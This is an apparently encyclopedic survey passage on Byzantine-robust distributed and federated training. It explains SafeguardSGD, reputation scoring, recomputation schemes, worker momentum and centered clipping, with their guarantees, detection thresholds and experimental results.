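The theorem also assumes that the server's only information about the loss comes from the workers. If the server has some trustworthy data of its own, it can compute gradients that no attacker has altered. In the numerical example, about one in 30 of these gradients would be rare ones in the first problem, and none would be in the second. The chance of drawing no rare gradient in 100 draws in the first problem is about 3 per cent.

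In the extreme case, the server could ignore the workers and train on its own gradients. It would need no memory and have no Byzantine error floor, but it would lose the benefit of the other machines. Practical methods, such as Gauntlet and the method of Molodtsov and colleagues, instead use trusted data to score the workers' updates.

Ruan and colleagues exclude such methods from their analysis because a server often has no clean dataset. In federated learning, the data may be private or differ between devices, so a small sample at the server may not represent the honest workers' data. A biased sample could lead the server to favour the wrong updates even without an attack.

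### A floor that depends on the rule, 2026

Theorem II gives a floor of order δσ² for the squared gradient, but the best general guarantee for a κ-robust rule without momentum has a floor of order κσ². The two floors are similar for the best rules, but for others κ can be far larger than δ, which left open whether the guarantee was too loose.

Ruan and colleagues proved in 2026 that it cannot be improved, apart from constant factors, if κ is the only thing known about the rule. For any κ and B with κB² < 1, they construct a problem and a κ-robust rule for which, after enough rounds,

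E‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ c · κσ²/(1 − κB²)

where c is again a constant, and B describes how far differences between honest workers' gradients grow with the gradient itself. If the workers have identical data, B = 0 and the floor is of order κσ².

The proof uses two honest workers and no Byzantine ones. In the case B = 0, the loss is μx²/2, and each worker sends μx + σ or μx − σ with equal probability. Half the time the workers send the same gradient, so there is no spread and a κ-robust rule must return their average. Otherwise, one sends μx + σ and the other μx − σ. Their average is μx and their spread is σ², so the rule's output may differ from the average by up to √κ · σ. Ruan and colleagues define a rule that always makes the largest permitted error in the same direction, and so here returns μx − √κ · σ.

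The error averages −√κ · σ/2 over all rounds, so the model settles around x = √κ · σ/(2μ) instead of 0. The squared gradient at that point is κσ²/4. For the trimmed mean with 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, the upper bound on κ is 2.7, which gives a squared gradient of about 0.68σ², roughly 80 times that at the midpoint in Theorem II.

The trimmed mean may do better than that comparison suggests, because the 2026 bound applies to a single worst-case rule that was built for the proof and that nobody would use. Theorem II, by contrast, applies to every permutation-invariant algorithm. Ruan and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that κ sets the fundamental limit when it is much larger than δ. More precisely, κ limits what anyone can prove from κ-robustness alone. A particular rule may have a large κ because of a few unusual arrangements of vectors that an attacker cannot produce in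 every round.

Their experiments suggest that ordinary rules suffer from noise, though not by the amount the bound predicts. They trained a small network on MNIST using 17 workers with similar data, mini-batches of one image and no attackers. Without momentum, the per-round rules performed much worse than plain averaging with momentum. When the workers also used momentum, the same rules performed nearly as well as plain averaging.

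## SafeguardSGD and the removal of suspects, 2020–2026

A server can avoid the error floor of memoryless rules by recording what each worker sends. ByzantineSGD kept such records in 2018, but its guarantee covered only convex losses. In September 2020, Allen-Zhu and colleagues released SafeguardSGD, which extends the idea to non-convex losses such as those of neural networks. The server adds up each worker's gradients over two time windows, removes workers whose totals differ too much from the majority's, and averages the gradients of the rest.

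### The algorithm

The server divides training into short windows of T₀ rounds and long windows of T₁ rounds. Gₜ is the set of workers it trusts in round t, and at the start it trusts everyone. Each round has four steps:

1. Every worker in Gₜ sends a gradient gᵢ. The server divides it by |Gₜ|, the number of trusted workers, and adds the result to two totals for that worker, Bᵢ for the current short window and Aᵢ for the current long one. Each total restarts at zero when its window ends.
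2. The server chooses a reference B_med, which can be any trusted worker's Bᵢ that lies within a distance τ₀ of the totals of more than n/2 workers. It chooses A_med in the same way, with a larger distance τ₁.
3. Worker i stays in the trusted set for the next round only if ‖Bᵢ − B_med‖ ≤ 2τ₀ and ‖Aᵢ − A_med‖ ≤ 2τ₁.
4. The server averages the gradients from Gₜ, adds a little random noise ξₜ and takes a step:

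xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η · ( ξₜ + (sum of gᵢ over Gₜ) / |Gₜ| )

Both totals are vectors, whereas Aᵢ in ByzantineSGD was a single number. Because of the division in step 1, a worker's total measures how far that worker has moved the model, apart from the learning rate.

SafeguardSGD uses the reference totals in place of a median, as ByzantineSGD does. The server sets τ₀ so that any two honest workers' totals almost certainly lie within τ₀ of each other, which keeps every honest worker's total within 2τ₀ of the reference.

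The computation grows only with the number of workers times the number of parameters, as in ordinary training, but the server must store two vectors the size of the model for each worker. With 25 workers and a billion parameters, that is 50 billion numbers, or 200 gigabytes at four bytes each.

### Why there are two windows

ByzantineSGD needed its second total because a worker could choose its errors according to the model's position. SafeguardSGD deals with this by keeping the short window so short that the gradient changes almost linearly while it lasts. If x₀ is the model at the start of the window and H is the matrix of second derivatives there, then

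∇f(xₜ) ≈ ∇f(x₀) + H(xₜ − x₀)

An error eₜ does harm according to its inner product with this gradient. The first part, ∇f(x₀), is constant, so the harm along it depends only on the sum of the errors, which the server limits. In the second part, the displacement xₜ − x₀ comes partly from honest gradients, which the proof treats separately, and partly from earlier errors. If H is the identity matrix, the harm from earlier errors is proportional to

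Σₜ ⟨e₁ + … + eₜ₋₁, eₜ⟩ = ½ · ( ‖e₁ + … + e_T‖² − Σₜ ‖eₜ‖² )

This quantity is also small when the sum of the errors is small. Keeping that sum small over about 1/η rounds is therefore enough to reach a stationary point.

The second, longer window is for saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still curves downwards in some direction. A small random displacement in that direction grows by a factor of only about 1 + ηc per round, where c is the downward curvature, so leaving the saddle takes on the order of 1/(ηc) rounds. With η = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the short window would last about 100 rounds and the long one about 1,000. Without a total over the longer window, Byzantine workers could keep pushing the model back towards the saddle. The noise ξₜ provides the initial displacement in the proof, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues left it out of their experiments and relied on gradient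 noise.

### The guarantee

Let Δ be the excess loss at the start, and let ε be the target for the squared length of the gradient. Leaving out constants and logarithms, SafeguardSGD reaches the target with high probability in a constant fraction of the rounds once

T ≈ Δ(δ² + 1/n)/ε²

With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, δ² + 1/n is 0.08, compared with 0.04 for 25 honest workers, so the attack at most doubles the order of the bound and leaves no error floor. If training must also avoid saddle points, ending where the loss curves downwards by no more than about ε^(1/4) in any direction, the bound grows by a factor of d, the number of parameters. For a network with billions of parameters, this is too large to be a practical guide.

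The proof for SafeguardSGD, like the one for ByzantineSGD, assumes that every honest gradient is within V of the true gradient. Allen-Zhu and colleagues state that normally distributed noise would add only logarithmic factors, but the guarantee still excludes noise with occasional very large values. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the standard lower bounds do not apply under such a strong assumption, so a faster algorithm may exist.

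### How long detection takes

Suppose a Byzantine worker shifts its gradient by 0.3σ in the same direction every round. After 1,000 rounds its errors add up to 300σ, while an honest worker's random errors add up to about √1,000 · σ, or 32σ. If the server removes any worker whose total is off by more than 5σ√t, it catches the attacker when

0.3σt = 5σ√t, so t = (5/0.3)² ≈ 280

Halving the shift makes detection take four times as long, about 1,100 rounds.

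SafeguardSGD uses a fixed threshold for each window instead of one that grows with t. The next table assumes thresholds of 5σ√T₀ and 5σ√T₁ and ignores the random part of the totals. Allen-Zhu and colleagues used the same windows of 500 and 3,000 rounds.

| Shift per round | Rounds to detection, short window | Rounds to detection, long window |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 112 | 274 |
| 0.3σ | 373 | 913 |
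| 0.15σ | never | 1,826 |
| 0.05σ | never | never |

The short window detects large shifts sooner, and the long window detects shifts too small for the short one. Neither detects an attacker that stays below about 0.09σ per round.

Measurements from training are consistent with this. After 100 rounds of a 0.3σ attack, honest workers' totals were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, while each Byzantine total was at least 12.5 from any honest one. If the noise were independent, the distance between a Byzantine total and an honest one would be about 2.2 times the distance between two honest totals.

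### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested SafeguardSGD in the same setting as their attack on ByzantineSGD, with ResNet-20 and ten workers, four of them Byzantine. Each worker used mini-batches of ten images, so an epoch took 500 rounds. The researchers trained for 140 epochs with three learning rates and reported the best result. Using only the six honest workers' gradients gave 91.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.0 per cent on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes.

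The table shows accuracy in per cent. Zeno, a rival method, scores each gradient by how much it lowers the loss on a small sample held by the server. The variance attack comes from *A Little Is Enough* and uses a shift of 0.3 standard deviations. In the delayed attack, Byzantine workers send gradients that are 1,000 rounds old. The last two rows show attacks designed against SafeguardSGD, in which Byzantine workers reverse their gradients and shrink them to 0.6 or 0.7 of their length.

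| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno | SafeguardSGD, CIFAR-100 | Best rival, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 33.4 | 68.0 | 10.9 |
| Reversed gradient | 92.1 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 57.0 | 22.4 | 68.1 | 10.9 |
| Relabelled images | 92.4 | 31.9 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 91.7 | 68.8 | 67.9 |
| Delayed gradient | 91.4 | 29.4 | 74.4 | 61.8 | 77.3 | 66.4 | 36.6 |
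| Reversed, × 0.6 | 89.3 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 12.5 | 74.5 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| Reversed, × 0.7 | 92.1 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 15.2 | 33.4 | 64.9 | 3.3 |

Under the variance and reversed-gradient attacks, SafeguardSGD removed all four Byzantine workers within 150 rounds, less than a third of the first epoch. It removed no workers under the relabelling and delay attacks, but the Byzantine workers' gradients did little or no harm in those cases.

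The rival methods' low scores exaggerate the value of memory. Under the reversed-gradient attack, plain averaging reached 81.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, well above all four rivals. Krum and the version of the geometric median tested both use a single worker's gradient, computed from only ten images, so they discard most of the data even when that worker is honest. The test also used four Byzantine workers out of ten, which exceeds Krum's limit of three. But even with three Byzantine workers, Krum's accuracy under the variance attack was only 22.4 per cent.

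The attack with a scale of 0.6 reduced SafeguardSGD's accuracy by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and eight on CIFAR-100, without triggering any removals. Six honest gradients and four reversed ones at that scale average to (6 − 2.4)/10 = 0.36 of the true gradient, so training still moves in the right direction but more slowly, while the noise does not shrink.

A scale of 0.7 would slow training further if the attackers went undetected, but at that scale the server began to catch them. It removed one, two and four attackers in the three CIFAR-10 runs, and two in each CIFAR-100 run. A simpler version with a single three-epoch window removed only one attacker across the three CIFAR-100 runs and reached 59.8 per cent accuracy instead of 64.9. The two versions performed almost equally under most other attacks, so this result is the clearest experimental evidence for the second window.

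SafeguardSGD showed a similar advantage over Krum in a later test. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (2026) used SafeguardSGD to train an image classifier with one malicious participant, and varied the strength of a disguised gradient reversal. SafeguardSGD removed the attacker in round 28 at strength 0.3 and in round 10 at strength 0.8, but did not remove it at strengths below 0.3. Krum, which cannot remove participants, selected the malicious gradient in about 35 per cent of rounds at strengths of 0.4 to 0.5.

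### Objections to removing workers

In the printed SafeguardSGD algorithm, the server updates the model with gradients from every worker it trusted at the start of the round, and removals take effect only in the next round. A worker could therefore ruin the model with one enormous vector before being removed. ByzantineSGD avoids this by testing the current gradient before the update. Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume that Byzantine errors, like honest ones, are at most V, because the server can easily add a similar test. Honest gradients are never more than 2V apart, so a vector further than that from most of the others must come from a Byzantine worker. An implementation that copies only the printed steps lacks this test and is unsafe.

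The constants in the proof make the removal thresholds too loose for practical use. With ten workers, a failure probability of 0.01 and the windows from the experiments, undivided totals could deviate by about 1,500V in the short window and 3,700V in the long one without triggering removal. A worker that erred by V in every round would reach only 500V and 3,000V, so it would never be removed.

The first version of the experiments set the thresholds with a trial run of 20 epochs. The main text still says that the server must be able to run the task on an honest worker beforehand, but a footnote explains that the later version dropped this step. Instead, the server finds each worker's distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour and takes the worker with the smallest such distance, S, as the reference. It then removes anyone further from the reference than

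1.5 · max(S, 5)

With six honest workers out of ten, each honest worker has five honest neighbours, so S automatically grows as the honest workers' totals spread out. The constant 5 prevents removals while the totals are small. It depends on the size of the gradients in this task, so the rule still needs some tuning for other tasks. In one place, the paper prints the formula with a minimum instead of the maximum. That version would eventually remove honest workers as their totals drift apart.

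Karimireddy and colleagues call permanently removing a suspected worker a high-risk decision. If the worker is honest, the server loses its data and computing power for the rest of training, and the Byzantine fraction among the remaining workers rises. The risk is greater in federated learning, where an honest participant may look unusual because its data are unusual. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often mistake honest participants for malicious ones.

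Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue that a worker can defeat defences based on past behaviour by acting honestly until the last few iterations and then attacking. Their criticism was aimed at methods that learn a profile of each worker. Using windows largely solves this problem. In a run of 70,000 rounds, a total over the whole run with a threshold of 5σ√T would need about 4,400 rounds to catch a new shift of 0.3σ. With a window of 500 rounds, detection takes at most about 750 rounds, even if the attack begins midway through a window. When Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested a worker that began attacking after half an epoch, its distance from the reference immediately began to grow in proportion to time.

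Windows cannot catch an attack that begins too late for any total to reach its threshold before training ends. The guarantee does not rule this out, because it covers a constant fraction of the rounds, not the final model specifically. A small learning rate at the end of training limits the damage, but each gradient must still be tested to guard against a single large vector in the last round.

### Resetting the list of suspects

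Allen-Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that readmits all removed workers at the end of each long window. The guarantee still holds because the proof applies to each window separately. An honest worker removed by mistake is excluded for at most one window, and a machine that fails temporarily can contribute again after it recovers. Resets also allow workers to exchange identities between windows, but not within one.

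When the server resets its trusted set, Byzantine workers return along with any honest workers removed by mistake. If the server needs 150 rounds to catch the Byzantine workers and resets every 3,000, they are active for about 5 per cent of training. Under the variance attack, accuracy remained good with a reset every six epochs. Karimireddy and colleagues object that the result depends on the choice of window. Frequent resets give attackers more time in the trusted set, while infrequent ones keep wrongly removed workers out for longer.

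### Scoring workers instead of removing them

A server can also give each worker a reputation score and use it as a weight, which avoids an all-or-nothing decision. Regatti, Chen and Gupta (2020), in *ByGARS*, assume that the server has a small clean dataset. In the faster of their two algorithms, ByGARS++, each worker's score qᵢ is a running average of how well its gradients agree with a gradient g_clean that the server computes itself:

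xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η · Σ qᵢgᵢ

qᵢ ← (1 − a) · qᵢ + a · ⟨gᵢ, g_clean⟩

If a worker always reverses its gradient, its score becomes negative and the server reverses the gradient back, so the worker still contributes to training. The method can therefore work when most or all of the workers are Byzantine, which is impossible without trusted data. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, seven of the eight workers were Byzantine and used a mixture of attacks.

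Regatti and colleagues prove convergence for strongly convex losses, but only if each attacker multiplies its own honest gradient by random numbers whose distribution never changes. Their proof therefore doesn't cover a worker that starts attacking late. Suppose a worker has earned a score of 1 and then starts reversing its gradients, so that their agreement with the clean gradient changes from 1 to −1. With a = 0.1, its score becomes negative in the seventh round after the switch. With a = 0.01, this takes 69 rounds, during which the server keeps adding harmful gradients to the model.

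Karimireddy and colleagues call reputation methods heuristic and say these methods rely on workers to report correct statistics. The second criticism doesn't apply to ByGARS, whose server computes the scores itself. It is relevant to *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026), which monitors the losses that participants report and gives suspects less weight for several rounds. In the paper's tests, the attacker manipulated its reported loss, which made it detectable. An attacker could instead report a normal loss and send a false update.

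SafeguardSGD adds up each worker's gradients across rounds and then tests the total, whereas many scoring methods test each round and then average the results. Testing each round first can discard the evidence of a time-coupled attack. Suppose a server flags any value more than two standard deviations from the mean. It flags an honest worker with normal noise in about 5 per cent of rounds, but never flags an attacker that always sends a value 0.3 standard deviations from the mean, so the attacker ends up with the better reputation.

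*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) illustrates this dependence on the underlying detector. In its simulations, strong detectors drove malicious participants' scores towards zero. With AutoDFL, an earlier system, malicious participants kept scores of up to about 0.85 when they planted hidden backdoors and data differed between participants.

Designers must also choose how quickly a score can recover. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), a fifth of the participants began reversing their gradients in round 10. Their scores fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30, while honest participants' scores stayed above 0.85. Some attackers partly regained their scores by temporarily behaving honestly. According to the paper, giving the old score a weight of 0.9 prevents rapid recovery. But such an average rises as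 quickly as it falls, so if honest updates receive the maximum score, a score of 0.3 returns to 0.85 in about 15 rounds.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) uses separate rates for penalties and recovery, so trust can fall quickly and return slowly. But it penalises everyone who took part in a round that made the model worse, so honest participants are temporarily trusted less if they share a round with an attacker. *FLARE* (2025) tries to catch intermittent attackers by combining scores for performance, statistical outliers and changes in behaviour over time.

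### Comparing updates with a participant's past

*FLDetector* (2022) uses history to predict what each participant should send next. It flags participants whose updates differ greatly from the predictions over several rounds. Because each prediction starts from the participant's own earlier updates, a constant error may become part of the prediction and go undetected.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed when participants had different data. The paper's own method, FLForensics, uses saved checkpoints to identify malicious participants after training. It identified them almost perfectly in the experiments, but because it runs after training, it cannot keep their updates out of the model.

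Gupta et al. (2022), in *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need*, combine long and short gradient histories, as SafeguardSGD does, but also try to distinguish malicious participants from unreliable ones. They report success with up to 47.5 per cent of participants malicious and 10 per cent unreliable.

### Recomputing gradients and banning cheats

All these methods must distinguish dishonesty from noise. Repeating computations and comparing the results avoids this problem but requires extra computation. In *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022) present Aspis, a scheme that gives each task to several workers so that every pair of workers shares some tasks. If at most b workers are Byzantine, a worker that disagrees with more than b others must disagree with at least one honest worker, so the server flags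 it as suspect. They prove convergence for strongly convex losses.

A second version, Aspis+, reshuffles the assignments every round, so a cheating worker soon disagrees with many others. It found all attackers within about five rounds, but the attackers in that test were chosen at random and could collude only to a limited extent. Both versions also repeat every computation, typically three times in the examples.

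Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, check only a random sample of the work. Their participants train on public data and communicate directly, without a trusted server:

1. A public random seed determines each participant's mini-batch, so anyone can recompute its gradient. Before the gradients are combined, every participant publishes a digital fingerprint of its own, which prevents it from changing the gradient later.
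2. After each step, the participants jointly generate random numbers that no attacker can predict. These numbers select m validators and the m participants whose work they will check.
3. A validator that finds a false gradient accuses its sender. Everyone then recomputes the gradient. They ban the sender if the accusation is correct and the validator if it is false.

Centered clipping limits the damage attackers can do before they are banned. An attacker who cheats less often is detected later, but this does not increase the expected number of false gradients it can send. A long record of good behaviour does not protect the attacker either, because each check depends only on the gradient being checked.

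The method also handles participants that refuse to send data or otherwise break the protocol. Any participant can remove another, but must then leave too. If a Byzantine worker does this to an honest one, the Byzantine fraction falls, for example from 7 of 16 workers (43.8 per cent) to 6 of 14 (42.9 per cent).

Gorbunov and colleagues prove convergence for convex and non-convex losses. In the non-convex case, leaving out constants, the number of rounds needed is

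T ≈ LΔ/ε + LΔσ²/(nε²) + n²δσ²/(mε)

The Byzantine term grows as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in SafeguardSGD's bound, so the attackers add almost nothing to the bound when ε is small enough. The lower bound of Alistarh and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes the server cannot verify gradients. However, ε may have to be very small for the advantage to appear. With 7 attackers out of 16, one validator and LΔ = 1, the Byzantine term is smaller than the noise term only when ε is below about 0.0006.

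In the main experiment, 16 participants trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Seven behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step until they were banned, which usually took fewer than 150 steps. A rough calculation that assumes one random check per step gives an average of about 37 steps. One validator was enough against most attacks, but the *A Little Is Enough* attack required two, which used an eighth of the group's computing power. Starting the attack at step 10,000 or attacking periodically made no significant difference.

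The method also helped ALBERT-large, a language model, recover from attacks by 7 of 16 machines. That test omitted the *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation attacks, because attackers would have needed an extra round of communication in every step to coordinate them.

Recomputation requires access to the original data, which rules it out when phones or hospitals must keep their data private. It also does not transfer directly to systems where each worker holds only some of the model's layers. *SENTINEL* (2026), which checks the intermediate results that such workers exchange, notes that guarantees for workers sending whole gradients are not directly comparable. An earlier approach gave every worker a duplicate and detected all the attacks tested, but it halved training speed.

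## Worker momentum and centered clipping, 2020–2026

SafeguardSGD's server keeps a record of every worker and uses it to decide which ones to trust. In a second kind of defence, each honest worker keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead of its latest gradient. The server then combines these averages with a per-round rule such as the median. The averages are less noisy than single gradients, which makes it harder for attackers to disguise harmful updates as noise.

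### Momentum at the server or at the workers

Boris Polyak proposed momentum in 1964 to speed up optimisation. It replaces the latest gradient g with a running average m of recent ones:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

In ordinary distributed training, the result is the same whether the server or the workers compute the running average, because the average of the workers' running averages equals the running average of their average gradient. This is not true of the median or Krum, so with a robust rule it matters whether the running average is taken before or after the workers' gradients are combined.

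El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, who also designed Bulyan, proposed in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) that the workers compute momentum before the server applies its robust rule. They first released this work in February 2020.

An earlier example shows why worker momentum helps. Suppose 60 per cent of honest gradients are −1 and 40 per cent are +2, so the true mean is 0.2. With many workers, the median is −1 in almost every round. A server that averages these medians over time still gets −1. If each worker instead averages its own gradients over time with β = 0.9, the averages cluster around 0.2, and their median is about 0.19.

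When attackers push the median in the same direction every round, momentum at the server smooths out the honest workers' random errors but leaves the push unchanged.

El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the benefit as a lower ratio of noise to gradient length. They write in their abstract that the method reduces this ratio "despite increasing the variance". The variance increases because the traditional form of momentum, m ← g + βm, adds gradients up without the factor 1 − β, but the length of the vector increases more. With β = 0.9 and a steady true gradient, the standard deviation grows 2.3 times and the length grows tenfold.

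Krum's guarantee applies only if the true gradient is long enough relative to the standard deviation of a single honest gradient. With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, its length must be more than 11.3 times that standard deviation. If the true gradient changes slowly, worker momentum lowers this threshold to about 2.6 times at β = 0.9 and 0.8 times at β = 0.99.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested 736 training configurations, covering the two attacks from 2019 and six defences, and ran each five times. Whenever an attack reduced the best accuracy by at least 20 per cent, worker momentum increased that accuracy, and in more than 60 per cent of these cases it recovered at least 20 per cent. Karimireddy and colleagues note that El Mhamdi and colleagues did not prove that training converges.

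### The algorithm and its effect on noise

Karimireddy and colleagues supplied a proof later in 2020. Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

1. The server sends the parameters x to all workers.
2. Each honest worker computes a mini-batch gradient gᵢ, updates its average mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ and sends mᵢ. A Byzantine worker sends any vector it likes.
3. The server applies a robust rule F to the n vectors and takes a step, x ← x − η · F(m₁, …, mₙ).

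Each worker stores one extra vector the size of the model. The server stores nothing for individual workers, whereas SafeguardSGD's server stores two vectors for each worker.

The reduction in noise follows from writing out the average:

mᵢ = (1 − β) · (latest gradient + β · previous gradient + β² · the one before + …)

If the errors in different rounds are independent, the variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight. After enough rounds, the variance of mᵢ is

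(1 − β)² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) · σ² = (1 − β)²/(1 − β²) · σ² = (1 − β)/(1 + β) · σ²

At β = 0.9, the factor is 0.1/1.9, or 0.053, so the standard deviation falls to 23 per cent of its original value. At β = 0.99, the factor is 0.005 and the standard deviation falls to 7 per cent. Sending these averages reduces noise as much as using mini-batches 19 or 199 times larger, but the workers compute no additional gradients.

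The drawback of worker momentum is that it adapts slowly. At β = 0.99, if the true gradient suddenly changes, it takes 69 rounds for newer gradients to make up half of the average.

### Why the impossibility proof does not apply

The server's rule uses only the vectors from the current round, and their order doesn't affect the result. The method is still history-aware, because each vector is a running average of one worker's gradients across rounds. If the gradients were reshuffled among the workers in every round, each average would mix gradients from different workers, and the server would compute a different update.

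The two problems from the impossibility proof show the effect. The numerical version has 160 workers. In the first problem, all of them are honest and occasionally send a large gradient. In the second, 32 Byzantine workers send all the large gradients, and the 128 honest workers send exact gradients.

With worker momentum at β = 0.99 and the model held fixed, every worker's average in the first problem is near x − 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. In the second problem, the 128 honest workers' averages are exactly x, whatever the Byzantine workers send. So the median is close to the true gradient in both problems.

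Unlike SafeguardSGD, the method doesn't classify workers as honest or Byzantine, so it can't wrongly expel an honest worker, but attackers remain in the group for the whole run.

### What an adaptive attacker can still do

Byzantine workers can adapt by measuring the spread of the honest workers' averages and keeping their own vectors within it. The formula from *A Little Is Enough* still works, but its shift is now a multiple of a smaller standard deviation. The table shows the formula applied to 5 Byzantine workers out of 25. The fourth column gives the largest shift at which Krum would still select an attacker, assuming that the model has many parameters and the five Byzantine vectors are identical.

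| β | Standard deviation of honest vectors | Shift from *A Little Is Enough* | Largest shift that fools Krum | Rounds until newer gradients have half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | 0.25σ | 1.25σ | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ | 0.057σ | 0.29σ | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.071σ | 0.018σ | 0.089σ | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.022σ | 0.0056σ | 0.028σ | 693 |

An attacker that ignored the change and kept sending a shift of 0.25σ would still defeat Krum at β = 0.9, but not at β = 0.99.

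The adapted errors also point the same way in every round, so they add up. If β stays fixed, the attackers can hold the model at a point where the true gradient offsets their shift. With the median as the defence, the squared gradient at that point is about 0.06σ² without momentum and 0.0003σ² at β = 0.99, so momentum with a fixed β lowers the error floor but does not remove it.

### The convergence theorem

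To remove the floor, β must move closer to 1 as the planned number of rounds grows. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this for any rule F whose expected squared error is at most cδρ², where c is a constant and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. This error bound corresponds roughly to κ = 2cδ.

Their Theorem VI covers non-convex losses and noise with bounded variance. With a suitable learning rate and α = 1 − β, and treating c, the smoothness limit L and the initial excess loss Δ as constants, the average of E‖∇f(x)‖² over T rounds is at most of order

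√( σ²(1/n + δ)/T )

When the honest workers draw from the same data, the error bound shrinks to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Without Byzantine workers, the rate matches that of ordinary SGD with n workers. With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25 (δ = 0.2), 1/n + δ is 0.24 instead of 0.04, so reaching the same target takes about six times as many rounds. Adding workers at the same δ barely helps, since 100 workers reduce 1/n + δ only to 0.21.

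SafeguardSGD's bound contains δ² instead of δ, and the same attack only doubles the number of rounds. But SafeguardSGD assumes a hard limit on every honest worker's error, while Theorem VI allows occasional very large errors. Karimireddy and colleagues say that the δ term cannot be improved, comparing it to a known limit on estimating a mean from corrupted data.

The reason α must shrink with T is visible in an intermediate step of the proof. Apart from terms that come from the start of training, the bound is

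4Δ/(ηT) + 20ασ²/n + 10cδασ²

If α stays fixed, the last two terms remain however long training lasts. Making α very small from the outset does not work either, because the average covers about 1/α rounds and the model moves a distance proportional to η in each, so the oldest gradients are soon out of date. The proof limits this effect by setting α = 8Lη, so a smaller α requires a smaller learning rate, which increases the first term. The terms balance when both α and η are proportional to 1/√T.

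For example, with L = Δ = σ = 1, 5 Byzantine workers out of 25 and a good rule with c = 1, the theorem sets β to about 0.965 for a run of 10,000 rounds and 0.9965 for a million. It requires a larger β and a smaller learning rate when there are more Byzantine workers. A formula in the paper's discussion has 1/n + δ in the numerator of α, which would mean the opposite, but it belongs in the denominator according to both the theorem and the surrounding text.

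The proof has three parts:

1. **The honest vectors are close together.** In round t, the expected squared distance between two of them is at most 2σ²(α + (1 − α)^(t−1)). The second term fades after the first rounds. All honest workers receive the same parameters, so their averages are out of date in the same way, and the delay gives attackers no extra room.
2. **The loss falls if the update is accurate.** In each round, the loss falls by at least η/2 times the squared gradient, minus η times two squared errors. One is the robust rule's error, which part 1 limits to about 2cδασ². The other is the difference between the honest workers' average momentum and the current gradient.
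3. **The second error stays small.** It shrinks by a factor of about 1 − 2α/5 each round, while fresh noise adds 2α²σ²/n. These balance at 5ασ²/n, apart from small terms caused by the movement of the model.

Adding up the changes in loss over all T rounds gives the bound above. Part 1 requires that the honest workers have similar data and that the same workers stay honest in every round. If their data differ, their averages differ even without noise.

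### A faster version

Karimireddy and colleagues also give a version that corrects the delay, using a technique called momentum-based variance reduction. Each worker computes two gradients from the same mini-batch, one at the current parameters xₜ and one at the previous parameters xₜ₋₁, and sends

dᵢ ← gᵢ(xₜ) + (1 − α) · (dᵢ − gᵢ(xₜ₋₁))

The difference between the two gradients measures how the gradient changed when the model was updated. Because both gradients come from the same examples, much of their noise cancels. The worker can therefore correct its old average for the new parameters and average over about T^(2/3) rounds instead of √T.

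This version needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε^(3/2), instead of 1/ε², to bring the squared gradient down to ε. For ε = 0.01, leaving out constants, that is 1,000 rounds with two gradients each, instead of 10,000 rounds. The improvement depends on the stronger assumption that mini-batch gradients, and not just the exact gradient, change smoothly with the parameters. The proof also uses a batch of size T in the first step to simplify the calculation. The experiments tested only ordinary momentum.

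### Centered clipping

Worker momentum needs a robust rule at the server, and Karimireddy and colleagues designed one called centered clipping. It starts from a reference point v, normally the update from the previous round. The server measures how far each worker's vector is from v, shortens any deviation longer than a radius τ, and adds the average deviation to v:

F(m₁, …, mₙ) = v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

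In the seven-worker example, the honest workers send 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.35, and both Byzantine workers send 100. Suppose the last update was 0.9 and τ is 0.5. The honest deviations are −0.3, 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.45, and clipping shrinks each Byzantine deviation from 99.1 to 0.5. The seven deviations then average 0.21, and adding this to the last update gives 1.11, compared with an honest average of 1.0.

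With centered clipping, one Byzantine worker can pull the result at most τ/n (0.07 here) away from the reference. The rule shortens large deviations instead of discarding them, so honest workers with unusual mini-batches still contribute. It takes less computation than Krum because the server compares each vector with one reference point instead of every other vector.

If the clipping radius τ is too small, the server shortens honest vectors and biases their average by up to about ρ²/τ. If it is too large, the Byzantine workers can move the result by up to δτ. The two errors are equal when τ = ρ/√δ, and each squared error is then δρ², the best possible order when only the variance is bounded. Malinovsky and colleagues point out that the radius in this analysis depends on the spread of the honest vectors, which the server does not know.

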